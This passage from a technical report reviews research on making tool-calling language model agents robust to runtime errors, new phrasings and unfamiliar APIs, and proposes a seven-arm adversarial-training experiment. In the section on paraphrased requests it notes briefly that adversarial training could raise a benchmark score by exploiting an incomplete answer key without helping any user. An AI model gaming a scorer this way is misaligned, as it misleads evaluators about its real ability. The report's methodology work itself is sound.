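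| Wait, then repeat it | The service has received too many calls |
| Change the call | A parameter no longer exists |
| Stop and tell the user | The service rejects the user's credentials, or no tool can do the job |

If an experimenter leaves timeouts out of training but keeps server errors, the model still practises repeating a call, so the test shows whether it applies a familiar response to an unfamiliar message. Leaving out the whole first row tests whether the model can find that response on its own. Success there would support a much stronger claim.

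The test should also include tasks on which the new response would be wrong. A timeout from `book_table` doesn't show whether the booking went through, so a model that always repeats the call may book two tables. The model should check for an existing booking before trying again.

An adversary that only rewrites requests automatically leaves all runtime errors out of training. One that writes tool results may produce the kind of error reserved for testing unless it is restricted to a fixed list of permitted errors. A paper that uses the word "adversarial" may not involve an adversary or test on a held-out kind of error. Lewandowska's *Beyond Success Rate*, for example, uses "adversarial fine-tuning" to mean supervised training on synthetic examples of recovery, and does not report holding out any type of fault.

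### AgentRobustBench

The best data on kinds of failure come from Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*. They took 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks, including BFCL, and altered them in 22 ways. Each kind of alteration corresponds to a bug report from real agent software or to a published finding. Not every alteration suits every task, so the benchmark has 3,522 altered tasks. They tested 21 models, most with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

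The last column of the table shows how far accuracy typically fell below the same model's accuracy on the unaltered, or clean, tasks.

| Group, with the paper's name for it | Types | Example | Typical drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (observation) | 4 | A typo in the request | Under 5 |
| Extra tools (action) | 6 | A second tool with the same name and the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 |
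| Misleading metadata (reward) | 6 | A tool with "Budget" in its name and a higher price in its description | About 40 |
| Runtime errors (transition) | 6 | The first call times out | About 30 |

Larger models were not reliably more robust. Under runtime errors, Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points and Qwen3-8B lost 29.3.

To test how a model handles a runtime error, a program intercepts the model's first call and returns an error message. The model then gets another turn and earns full credit if it makes the correct call. This is a reasonable test for a timeout, but a doubtful one for invalid or expired credentials, because repeating the call would fail again in a real service and a good model would tell the user. After a message about too many calls, the model should wait, but the test gives it no way to do that.

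Zhou and colleagues' detailed results contradict their claim that the type of error matters little compared with the choice of model. OpenAI's o4-mini made the correct call after 62% of timeouts and 67% of malformed responses, but only 7% of rate limits and 10% of rejected credentials. At least some of those low scores probably reflect good judgement.

### Runtime errors that training never included

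Zhou and colleagues also tested ToolRL-DR, a training recipe that uses domain randomisation. "Domain" here means the conditions of a task, not its subject area. They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ToolRL, an existing reinforcement learning recipe, and replaced ToolRL's roughly 4,000 clean training examples with altered ones. The alterations came in equal shares from the 16 types that change wording, extra tools or metadata. None of the training examples contained a runtime error, and no adversary chose the alterations.

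The drop under runtime errors was 31.5 points for the model trained on clean examples and 23.1 points for the model trained on altered examples. Zhou and colleagues describe this as closing about 27% of the gap. That percentage compares the gain with having no drop at all, whereas a transfer ratio would compare it with the gain from training on runtime errors. The transfer ratio is unknown because they trained no model on runtime errors.

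Their explanation is that the model became more persistent. The six runtime errors gave 1,194 test runs, and they sorted the failed ones into two kinds:

| Result | Clean training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call after the error | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

The model trained on altered examples gave up 140 fewer times than the model trained on clean ones. It made 106 more correct calls and 34 more wrong ones, so most of the extra attempts seem to have succeeded. In a printed example of giving up, the model trained on clean examples responds to a timeout by asking the user to repeat a token that was already in the conversation.

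Zhou and colleagues tested persistence directly by repeating the error, with up to three timeouts in a row. The clean-trained model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They did not run this test on the other model, so we don't know whether it would have kept trying.

The untrained model's drop was 23.7 points, almost the same as after randomised training, which changes the interpretation of the whole result. The next table gives accuracy in percent.

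| Tasks | Untrained | Clean training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| All runtime errors | 37.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 |
| Timeout | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Internal server error | 39.7 | 33.7 | 47.2 |
| Malformed response | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Response in an unexpected format | 35.7 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| Too many calls | 19.1 | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Rejected credentials | 19.6 | 10.6 | 21.6 |

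Clean training made the model worse at recovering from errors, lowering its accuracy by 4.8 points. That drop accounts for more than half of the 8.9-point gap between the two trained models. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples hurt recovery far more. A 3B model trained that way got 59.8% of clean tasks right but only about 2% of tasks with a runtime error.

The remaining gain of 4.1 points over the untrained model is hardly larger than the 3.5 points that the same training added on clean tasks. It is about twice its standard error if all 1,194 test runs are treated as independent, but they aren't, because each task is used in six runs. Leaving out the two doubtful error types raises the gain slightly, to 5.6 points, from 46.0% before any training to 51.6% after randomised training. Some transfer to runtime errors is likely, but it is much smaller than the comparison with the clean-trained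 model suggests.

A second model, trained on half clean and half altered examples, scored 42.6% under runtime errors, slightly higher than the model trained only on altered ones, so a larger share of altered data didn't improve the score. The comparison uses only one training run of each kind, and other researchers had released the clean-trained model. The published margins of error account for the choice of test tasks but not for differences between training runs.

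### A transfer ratio for misleading metadata

A smaller experiment in the same paper is a real leave-one-out test. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on altered wording and extra tools, and another on both of those plus misleading metadata. Each run used 1,881 distinct examples, repeated to make 3,905, and the same number of training steps. They tested both models on 696 tasks with misleading metadata.

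Accuracy was 18.8% for the clean-trained model, 23.0% without the left-out group in training and 30.3% with it. The transfer ratio is

(23.0 − 18.8) ÷ (30.3 − 18.8) = 4.2 ÷ 11.5 ≈ 0.37

Training on other alterations gave a little over a third of the benefit of training on misleading metadata directly. The gain from the other alterations was 4.2 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8). If the gain from direct training is held fixed, the ratio of the two gains could be between 0.14 and 0.59.

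The ratio also depends on the baseline. Both runs started from the untrained model, which scored 16.2%, and measuring from that model gives 6.8 ÷ 14.1, or 0.48. That figure includes any gains that any kind of practice with tool calls would have produced. Measuring from the clean-trained model removes most of those gains, so 0.37 is the better estimate of what the alterations contributed.

The result would look even better if measured by drops instead of accuracy. The drop was 45.0 points for the clean-trained model, 38.8 without metadata in training and 34.5 with it, so training without metadata achieved 0.59 of the reduction. But the 38.8-point drop is smaller partly because that model scored lower on clean tasks, 61.8% against 64.8% for the other new run. Absolute accuracy is a safer measure because a model's drop can shrink when it gets worse at clean tasks.

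The left-out group was also fairly close to the training data. One of the "extra tools" alterations adds a tool that does nearly the same job as the correct one, and most of the metadata tests involve a choice between two such tools. The ratio of 0.37 therefore describes transfer between related kinds of failure, and transfer from rewritten requests to timeouts could easily be lower.

Some of the test's answers also look wrong. In 288 of the 696 tasks, the new correct answer is a tool with an abbreviated name. In one printed example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the test counts `cou_info.cap` as correct and `country_info.capital` as a mistake, although both are available and the user states no preference. On these tasks o4-mini scored 10% to 11%, compared with 55% to 61% on the other metadata tasks. Anyone who repeats the experiment should report these tasks separately.

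Tasks with extra tools give no usable ratio, because direct training didn't help. The model trained on clean data scored 49.5% on them, and the model whose training included all 16 types of alteration scored 49.6%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that model size limits performance on these tasks.

### From programming puzzles to customer service

The remaining studies in this section don't use an adversary either, so they can't show how much one would add in a new domain. They do show how much varied or difficult practice can help a model.

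Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, trained models on programming problems and tested them on customer service. They used a language model to break each problem's solution into tools. In one problem, the model being trained must find the number in a sorted list that is closest to a target. It isn't given the list, but it can call one tool for the list's length and the target, another for the number at a given position, and a third to submit its answer.

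To check that a task is solvable, Du and colleagues have another model write ten programs that call the tools, and they keep the task only if at least one program passes every test. From these, they select tasks that need between 10 and 256 tool calls and that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves in at most one of four attempts. Unlike Tool-R0, they can keep tasks that Qwen never solves, because a working program has already shown that a solution exists. The final collection has over 80,000 tasks in 13,000 environments.

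The table shows accuracy in percent before and after reinforcement learning on these tasks. τ-bench is the predecessor of Tau2-Bench.

| Model | τ-bench airline | τ-bench retail | Tau2-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 17.3 | 4.5 → 7.6 | 14.9 → 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.6 → 21.3 | 32.0 → 39.2 | 20.9 → 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.8 → 31.2 | 41.4 → 54.4 | 24.7 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.2 → 31.2 | 49.2 → 57.0 | 22.6 → 25.8 |
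| QwQ-32B | 37.6 → 43.2 | 37.7 → 43.0 | 26.1 → 30.7 |

Fourteen of the 15 scores rose, even though the training contained no customers, orders or company policies. This is stronger evidence of transfer to new domains than SENTINEL's gains, which came from training and testing in retail. The scores aren't fully independent, since both benchmarks include retail and airline tasks. The two largest Qwen models and QwQ-32B were also each trained only once. But a consistent rise across five models is unlikely to be due to chance.

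Du and colleagues trace the improvement to planning. After training, a model asked to heat a tomato lists the steps before it opens the fridge, while the original model opens the fridge right away. This explanation is consistent with the training tasks, which need 44 calls on average. Better planning would also explain why knowledge of any particular API mattered so little.

Even without an adversary, the 32B model improved more when its training tasks were filtered for difficulty. Its average score across six benchmarks, which also covered household tasks and reasoning, was 42.3% before training, 46.2% after training on unfiltered tasks and 49.6% after training on filtered ones. The filter also removed tasks with very few or very many tool calls, so difficulty may account for only part of the difference.

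The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation was smaller than Du and colleagues suggest. They write that supervised fine-tuning markedly degraded performance on new kinds of tasks. But imitating the ideal programs lowered the average only slightly, to 41.3%, and imitating a stronger model's successful runs raised it to 47.9%, 1.7 points below reinforcement learning.

The smallest model made more calls than any of the others, often because it repeated a failed call with the same arguments. A retry count like the one in the ToolRL-DR analysis should therefore separate useful repeats, such as those after a timeout, from repeats that can't succeed.

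No model in this experiment was trained on customer service, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated. The 32B model's 6-point gain on Tau2-Bench could be most of what direct training would have achieved or only a small part of it.

### Harder tasks inside a known domain

New tasks can also make a benchmark harder without adding a domain. *A Matter of TASTE* describes a method for building such tasks from the tools and policies of Tau2-Bench's airline, retail and telecom domains. The method starts with a sequence of tool calls and fits a story to it, whereas most benchmark writers start with the story. A small statistical model proposes sequences of tool names, a language model rejects implausible ones, and a clustering program picks a varied selection. Another language model then invents a customer and a set of records to fit each sequence.

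The last step makes the customer vague or uncooperative and adds misleading records to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. The correct tool calls stay the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the original benchmark, its corrected version, and the new tasks, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
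| Gemini-3-Flash | 82 → 56 | 87 → 55 | 94 → 61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 → 34 | 69 → 61 | 62 → 47 |
| Qwen-32B | 36 → 10 | 56 → 39 | 28 → 31 |

The new tasks use more than twice as many different combinations of tools, but difficult customers and misleading records seem to add more difficulty. In a separate test on airline and retail tasks, the last step alone lowered success rates by 36% to 55%, about as much as Gemini-3-Flash lost overall in the same domains.

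Each task must pass a trial run in which the model receives the correct calls as hints, but in shuffled order and with some arguments missing, so it has to get the missing values from the conversation. On original Tau2-Bench tasks with known faults, the reported precision and recall imply that the trial caught 15 of 17 bad tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* concludes that any task that passes is almost certainly valid, but 17 cases are limited evidence for such a strong claim.

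These tasks would make a useful middle step in a leave-one-out experiment. A model trained against an adversary in retail could be tested on the ordinary retail tasks, the harder retail tasks and then the left-out telecom tasks. If its gain disappears on the harder retail tasks, the training didn't carry over even within its own domain, which would be enough to explain a poor telecom score. If the gain remains on the harder retail tasks but disappears in telecom, the new domain is the likely cause. The harder tasks cost about $2.50 each to build, plus $10 per domain for the sequences.

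The simulated customer has to stay the same throughout. On the original retail tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 92% when Gemini-3-Flash played the customer and 69% when GPT-5.2 also played the customer. This 23-point difference is larger than any training gain in the CodeGym results.

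## Testing on new user phrasings

A test of new phrasings has to keep the tools, domain and tasks used in training and change only the wording of the requests. The new wording has to come from a source other than the adversary, because the adversary's rewrites share a style.

### One request in five wordings

In the earlier restaurant booking example, the user writes "Book a table for four at Rosa's, Friday at 7 pm", and the correct call is `book_table` with `time="19:00"` and `party_size=4`. The other tool, `free_times`, only lists free tables.

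| New wording | Effect on the reference answer | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| "Bok a tabel for four at Rosa's, Friday at 7 pm" | Keeps it | The same call |
| "Two couples for dinner at Rosa's this Friday, seven o'clock, please book it" | Keeps it | The same call, once the model has worked out the 4 |
| "rosas fri 7 table" | Needs a clarifying question | Ask how many people are coming |
| "Book a table for four at Rosa's on Fri" | Needs a clarifying question | Ask for the time |
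| "Does Rosa's have anything for four on Friday around 7?" | Changes the task | Call `free_times` and book nothing |

In the third wording, the 7 could even mean the number of people. The last wording is the most dangerous in a test, because a model that paraphrases politely can easily turn an instruction into a question. If the question keeps the old reference answer, the test rewards a booking that the user never asked for.

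Wordings that leave out a detail the model must ask for are still useful, because the tester can supply the detail when asked and score the call that follows. The tester can also score the decision itself, as the When2Call benchmark does by testing whether a model correctly chooses to call a tool, ask for information or recognise that the tools are insufficient. *When History Lies* (2026) used When2Call on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and found that its rate of unsupported tool calls fell from 50% before training to 34% after it.

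### Where the wordings can come from

| Source | What it misses | How to confirm the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typos that a program inserts | Changes in vocabulary, word order and amount of detail | Stop the program from altering names, numbers and dates |
| Paraphrases by a different model | Terse, muddled and incomplete requests | Have people write the call from the paraphrase alone |
| A simulated user over several turns | Much of the curtness and variety of real customers | Check that every necessary fact reached the model |
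| Logged requests from real users | The user's reasons, and people who gave up before writing | Have two people write the call independently, and set aside requests on which they disagree |

A program that adds typos by swapping neighbouring keys can change the meaning of a request, for example by turning "7 pm" into "8 pm". Zhou and colleagues, who built AgentRobustBench, used a language model to add typos instead. They found that stronger models tend to correct typos silently or refuse to add them, so the team used the older GPT-4o mini.

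Paraphrases should come from a different model family than the adversary, though this is only a partial safeguard because language models share many stylistic patterns. Reviewers should not see the reference answer before checking a paraphrase, since they might read the missing party size into the request.

Logs have the most realistic wording, but they lack reference answers. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary conversation logs generally don't record why users say what they say. If a user types "rosas fri 7 table", a reader can't tell what the 7 means unless a later turn clarifies it.

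Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, combine the style of real logs with tasks that already have reference answers. Their simulated user imitates short messages from two public collections of conversations, producing requests like "Book train, 2", and sometimes sends a message before finishing it, such as "I want to res". A second model tracks which facts have reached the agent and counts anything cut off as unsent, so the user supplies it later. Shim and colleagues rerun any conversation in which the user never conveyed everything the task needs. This keeps the reference answer valid, as long as the model that checks the conversations makes few mistakes.

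### Rephrased requests and larger toolkits

In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor of IBM Research measured the effect of paraphrasing. They had Llama 3.1 70B reword 200 single-turn requests from BFCL without changing their meaning or argument values.

They also tested the original requests with more tools in the prompt. Llama wrote related requests, a coding model wrote tools to serve them, and a filter removed any tool that did the same job as an original one. This raised the average number of tools from 2.7 to 5.6. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the nine models.

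| Model | Original | Reworded request | Larger toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 85.0 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5 | 76.5 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 77.0 | 88.5 |

Across all nine models, rewording cost between 8% and 19% of the original accuracy, and the larger toolkits cost between 1% and 8%. (The accuracies printed for Claude 3.5 Haiku are identical to those of GPT-4o mini and don't fit the percentages beside them, so they are probably a copying error. The averages below leave that model out.)

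Most of the drop in scores on reworded requests seems to come from how answers are scored. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70% to 90% of the errors were mismatched argument values. For example, one request asks about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the answer key accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". The reworded request says "Miami,FL". A model that passes "Miami, FL" to the right tool is correct, but it is marked wrong because that string isn't in the key.

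On average, rewording lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points. If mismatched values caused 70% to 90% of that loss, and all of those values were acceptable, the real loss was only 1.4 to 4.1 points. Some of the values were surely wrong, so the real loss could be higher, but nobody rescored the answers. The larger toolkits lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on average, so after correcting for scoring, the two changes may lower accuracy by about the same amount.

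Some of the remaining loss could come from paraphrases that changed the original meaning. One of the researchers read 50 of the 200 paraphrases and found no such changes, but the true rate could still be almost 6%, or about 12 faulty paraphrases in the full set.

The errors with larger toolkits look more like real mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool or making two calls instead of one. The scoring can still be harsh, though. When a user asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, a model with the larger toolkit retrieved the whole league table, and the scorer marked this as an error even though the table would contain the answer.

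### Why AgentRobustBench found a smaller drop

AgentRobustBench summarises these results as a degradation of 13% to 19%, whereas its own tests of altered wording lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. The 13% to 19% range matches the drops from rewording for the seven models outside the Claude family. It leaves out the Claude models, which lost 8% and 11%, and the much smaller drops from larger toolkits. These percentages are shares of the original accuracy, not percentage points.

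The 5-point figure is an average over four kinds of alteration, and only two of them, typos and paraphrases, change the user's request. The other two reword the descriptions of tools and parameters. Across the 21 models, the average drop over all four kinds was 2.7 points. If rewording the descriptions caused no drop, typos and paraphrases would average about 5.4 points, still well below 13.7.

AgentRobustBench also scores by fixed rules, so strict scoring alone can't explain the rest. The content of the paraphrases may matter more. Many of Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's paraphrases changed the form of a name, which an incomplete answer key penalises. The AgentRobustBench paraphrases may have changed fewer names. Its models also scored much lower on unaltered tasks, at 52% to 78%, so they had fewer successes to lose. With 199 tasks, each model's drop has a margin of error of about 7 points,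 so small differences between models could be due to chance.

The two studies suggest that faithful paraphrasing lowers these models' scores by about 5 points at most. Training against an adversary that only paraphrases can therefore do little to improve the model on typical requests. On a 200-item test, eliminating a real 3-point loss would change six answers.

Adversarial training could also produce a much larger gain that doesn't help any user. An adversary rewarded for mismatches would soon generate requests containing "Miami,FL", because they cause mismatches. Training on these requests would teach the model to write "Miami, Florida", which could raise its score on reworded BFCL requests by 10 points.

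A model can do well on average across ordinary paraphrases and still fail on rare wordings, which an adversary can search for. The adversary may also find more errors by changing the content of a request. In OpenAgent, for example, adding irrelevant detail lowered the score of the model trained with reinforcement learning by 30 points.

### Scoring reworded requests

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing the meaning of argument values instead of their exact text. A general similarity score is risky for tool calls because "7 pm" and "8 pm" are similar strings but result in different bookings. A language model could judge each answer, but *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) cites an audit in which the verdicts of BFCL version 4's judge mode differed from people's 20% of the time, which makes it too inaccurate to measure a drop of 3 points.

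*Notation Matters* (2026) defends exact matching because it avoids the cost and variability of a judge. The tester can make the answer key more complete and still keep most of that benefit. A program can first convert times, dates and place names to a standard form. A person then reads the remaining mismatches, without knowing which model produced them, and adds every acceptable value to the key. The tester should rescore all the models with the finished key, on both the original and the reworded requests.

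### Simulated customers and real ones

In conversation benchmarks such as Tau2-Bench, a simulated customer writes all the user messages. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind AgentRobustBench) tested how closely simulated customers resemble people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and repeated the tasks with 31 simulators.

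The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human users and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did when simulating users. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to give all their details at once, while a person might mention only a return and a first name.

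More capable models did not reliably imitate people better. In a trial on 50 tasks, instructions based on these findings made GPT-5-mini more like people in some respects, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Part of the gap in success rates has causes other than the agent's trouble with real wording. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. A person playing a role may skip part of the instructions, which leaves the database in the wrong state however well the agent performed. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people rated as successful 71% of the conversations that the automatic scorer had marked as failures.

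Phan and colleagues report an even larger gap with GPT-5.5 as the agent. They give 63.6% with people as users and 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading models as users. But 63.6% is also the figure for GPT-5.2 with people. If they reused that figure, part of their gap comes from the newer agent.

Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks, with four different models taking turns as the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on the customer model. This 8.9-point difference is smaller than the 23-point effect seen with GPT-5.2 on Tau2-Bench.

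Seshadri and colleagues also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 31% of attempts at tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and in 39% of attempts at tasks it had solved in three of the five. The researchers conclude that simulated success rates are too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones. Some of this pattern is probably chance, because they used the same five runs both to sort the tasks by difficulty and to calculate the simulated success rates. If the agent failed a task five times partly through bad luck, it would do better in new runs, whether the customer was simulated or human.

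Comparisons between groups of speakers don't have this problem. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. It got arguments wrong in 25% of conversations with the first group and 39% with the second. The error rate with the simulated user was 32%, so testing with that user alone would not have shown the difference between the groups. An adversary that writes only standard English would leave the same gap untested.

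Testing every task with people is expensive. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and several levels of difficulty. A training study should test both the adversarially trained model and its comparison model on that smaller set.

### Training with difficult users

Shim and colleagues found that small models trained only with cooperative users improved much less with difficult users than with cooperative ones. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that adding difficult users to the training doesn't reliably fix this.

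Bao and colleagues kept the tasks and the simulated customer the same but hid part of what the customer said. Before the agent read a reply, a program gave each sentence a fixed chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]". The customer didn't know what the agent had missed. The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models by reinforcement learning on Tau2-Bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when the chance of hiding each sentence was 40%. The last column gives this report's transfer ratio, calculated from their scores with hidden sentences as the new class.

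| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Trained on complete replies | Trained on masked replies | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Tau2-Bench | 32.0 | 41.2 | 39.2 | 1.28 |
| 4B, ToolWOZ | 69.0 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 0.97 |
| 2B, Tau2-Bench | 30.7 | 33.3 | 38.9 | 0.32 |
| 2B, ToolWOZ | 40.7 | 63.7 | 62.1 | 1.07 |

Three of the four ratios are close to 1 or above it. Here that means training on masked replies added nothing to training on complete replies, although such ratios would normally suggest excellent transfer. The 4B model trained on complete replies still lost 12.7 points on Tau2-Bench and 10.9 on ToolWOZ when sentences were missing, so a transfer ratio for phrasing should appear beside the remaining drop. The one low ratio comes from noisy results, where the difference between the two kinds of training was within two standard errors.

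A prompt that warned of incomplete replies made the model ask questions five times as often after a masked turn, but it changed success by only +1.9 points for the untrained model and −1.2 for the trained one. The model often failed to identify what was missing, and it flagged as missing about half of the details it had already received.

Bao and colleagues had more success with a method called STAGPO. Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note of what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. STAGPO also compares turns from different attempts when their notes describe the same situation, and gives more credit to the turns that led to better results.

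With 40% masking in both training and testing, the 2B model solved 76.8% of ToolWOZ tasks after STAGPO and 72.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With 20% masking, which was not used in training, it solved 81.5% and 74.3%. Either lead could be partly luck, since three runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points, but the 4B model also did better with STAGPO at every level of masking. The 20% test shows only modest transfer, because it uses a milder form of the training condition and not a new way of speaking.

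A more realistic user simulator may also help. Phan and colleagues trained one on human conversations and on people's own accounts of why they wrote each message, then froze it and used it to train an agent. They compared this agent with one trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. Across eight environments, the first agent did better with all nine simulators that were not used to train either agent.

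None of these training methods rewards the simulated user for making the agent fail, so the results don't show what an adversary would add. All nine test users were also language models. Phan and colleagues describe a related study by Suh and colleagues (2026), who varied the simulator used in training and tested the resulting assistants on 283 people as well as on other simulators. Showing that adversarial training helps with real users' wording would require a similar test with people.

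## Designing an experiment that isolates transfer

No study so far includes every comparison needed to attribute transfer to an adversary. Guo and colleagues compared adversarial rewrites with ordinary ones but didn't test a fixed adversary. Zhou and colleagues measured a transfer ratio, but without an adversary. The protocol below combines the missing comparisons in one experiment, mainly to test whether training against an adversary that learns improves a model's ability to call unfamiliar APIs more than training methods that use less compute.

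### Seven arms

The experiment has seven arms, or versions of the training, which all start from the same tool-calling model. Six arms use the same 1,700 seed requests plus 5,000 further examples that differ from arm to arm.

| Arm | The 5,000 further examples | What the difference from the row above shows |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None, and no training on the seeds | |
| More seed data | Labelled requests from the same source as the seeds | The value of ordinary practice |
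| Ordinary rewrites | A language model's rewordings of the seeds | The value of machine-written wording |
| Domain randomisation | Seeds with random changes from a fixed list, such as a different tone or a renamed parameter | The value of a wider range of changes |
| Frozen adversary | Valid failures found by a model that tries to cause errors with the same list of changes, but never trains | The value of aiming at failures |
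| Adapting adversary | Valid failures found by the same model while it trains to cause them | The value of training the adversary |
| Target class included | As in the row above, but half of the rewritten seeds involve the held-out APIs, domains and phrasings | The cost of leaving the target class out |

The comparison between the adapting and frozen adversaries matters most, because only the adapting one needs adversarial training. Acikgoz and colleagues write that static generation fails to sustain improvement, but an adversary that was never trained produced nearly three quarters of Tool-R0's gain. Both adversaries need the same prompt, permitted changes, validity filter and rule for keeping failures, so that they differ only in their weights. In both arms, the tool-calling model keeps training and the adversary always faces its newest version.

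A person should also check about 200 examples from each arm, because wrong reference answers collect in the three arms that keep only failures and could hide a real benefit.

### Equal data and equal compute

Every arm should train on the same number of examples, counted after the validity filter. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers wrote 11,000 sentences for each of three arms. Other workers then rejected more of the adversarial sentences than of the ordinary ones, which left 7,684 in the ordinary arm and 6,911 in the most adversarial arm.

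The same study's results are a reason to train for many rounds. Workers read a passage and wrote sentences that did or didn't follow from it. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. After four rounds, models trained on the first group's sentences did best on a test that experts had written without a model's help. By the twentieth round the order had reversed, and a model trained on the third group's sentences made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the first group's.

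Kaushik and colleagues' less favourable result for adversarial questions came from a single round. The 20-round study doesn't show transfer to new domains, because its training and test sentences were about the same ten passages, but it suggests that two rounds may be too few. Ten rounds of 500 examples use as much training data as two rounds of 2,500 and give the adversary more chances to respond to an improved model.

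Equal compute is harder to arrange, because training the adversary can take more compute than training the tool-calling model. In the frozen-adversary arm, the experimenter can use the adversary's share of the compute to generate more requests and keep the most varied valid failures. The arms without an adversary can't search in this way, so the experimenter should train a second version of each for longer and use whichever version does better on validation tasks.

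Experimenters should also use validation tasks to choose the learning rate and other settings. A high score against the adversary is a poor guide because it may only mean that the adversary is weak, as Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. They trained simulated robots with no adversary, random changes to mass and friction, one adversary, or several adversaries. They chose the settings on validation tasks, then tested ten training runs on eight further tasks. A tool-calling experiment can follow the same procedure, as long as the validation tasks contain nothing from the held-out classes.

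### Eight test cells

The test covers every combination of familiar or new API, domain and phrasing, which gives eight cells. In this example, the model trains on restaurant bookings, and a phone company is one of the new domains. The numbers are test items.

| API and domain | Wording like the seed data | Wording from real users |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar API, familiar domain (`book_table`) | 225 | 225 |
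| Familiar API, new domain (`send_message`, for the phone company) | 225 | 225 |
| New API, familiar domain (`create_reservation`) | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| New API, new domain (`change_data_plan`) | 1,400 | 1,400 |

Every test request is new, even in the first cell. "Familiar" wording comes from the people who wrote the seed data, because every trained arm was trained on their wording. The adversary's wording would favour the arm that trained on it.

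The second row separates the effect of a new domain from that of new tools, so it needs general-purpose tools that work in many domains, such as ones that send messages or search records. Each task appears once in each wording, so the effect of phrasing can be measured on the same tasks.

The experimenter should write down the contents of all eight cells before any training, run the overlap checks, and not run the test until the end. Choosing one main comparison in advance also helps, because eight independent cells, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Here the main comparison is between the adapting adversary and the frozen one, on all 5,600 items with new APIs.

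The new domains should also be varied. If all 2,800 items came from one phone company, the experiment would measure only how well the model handles that company, no matter how many items were added. Ten or more new domains, each scored separately, would be much better.

### Measuring losses

Adversarial training can improve a model's difficult calls while making it worse at other things, so the experiment needs to test both ordinary accuracy and correct refusals. For ordinary accuracy, the 2,501 single-turn requests in BFCL that need a call are nearly enough to detect a 2-point loss. They are a fair test only if BFCL played no part in any earlier decision.

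A program can make the refusal test by removing the correct tool from the prompt of each of the 5,600 items with new APIs. The model should then make no call, as long as no remaining tool can do the job. The original items test for the opposite error, refusing a request the model could have served. A smaller, handwritten set should cover requests with a missing detail, where the model should ask for it.

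### How many items the test needs

Two models that answer the same items will agree on most of them, and only the disagreements show which is better. Let d be the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right, and δ the difference in accuracy that the experiment should be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the number of items is

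n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² ÷ δ²

This formula, based on McNemar's test for paired results, is common in medicine. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, used it to plan a comparison of two screening tests. With d = 0.15, the formula gives about 2,940 items for δ = 0.02 and about 470 for δ = 0.05. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula for comparing language models, which gives almost the same numbers here.

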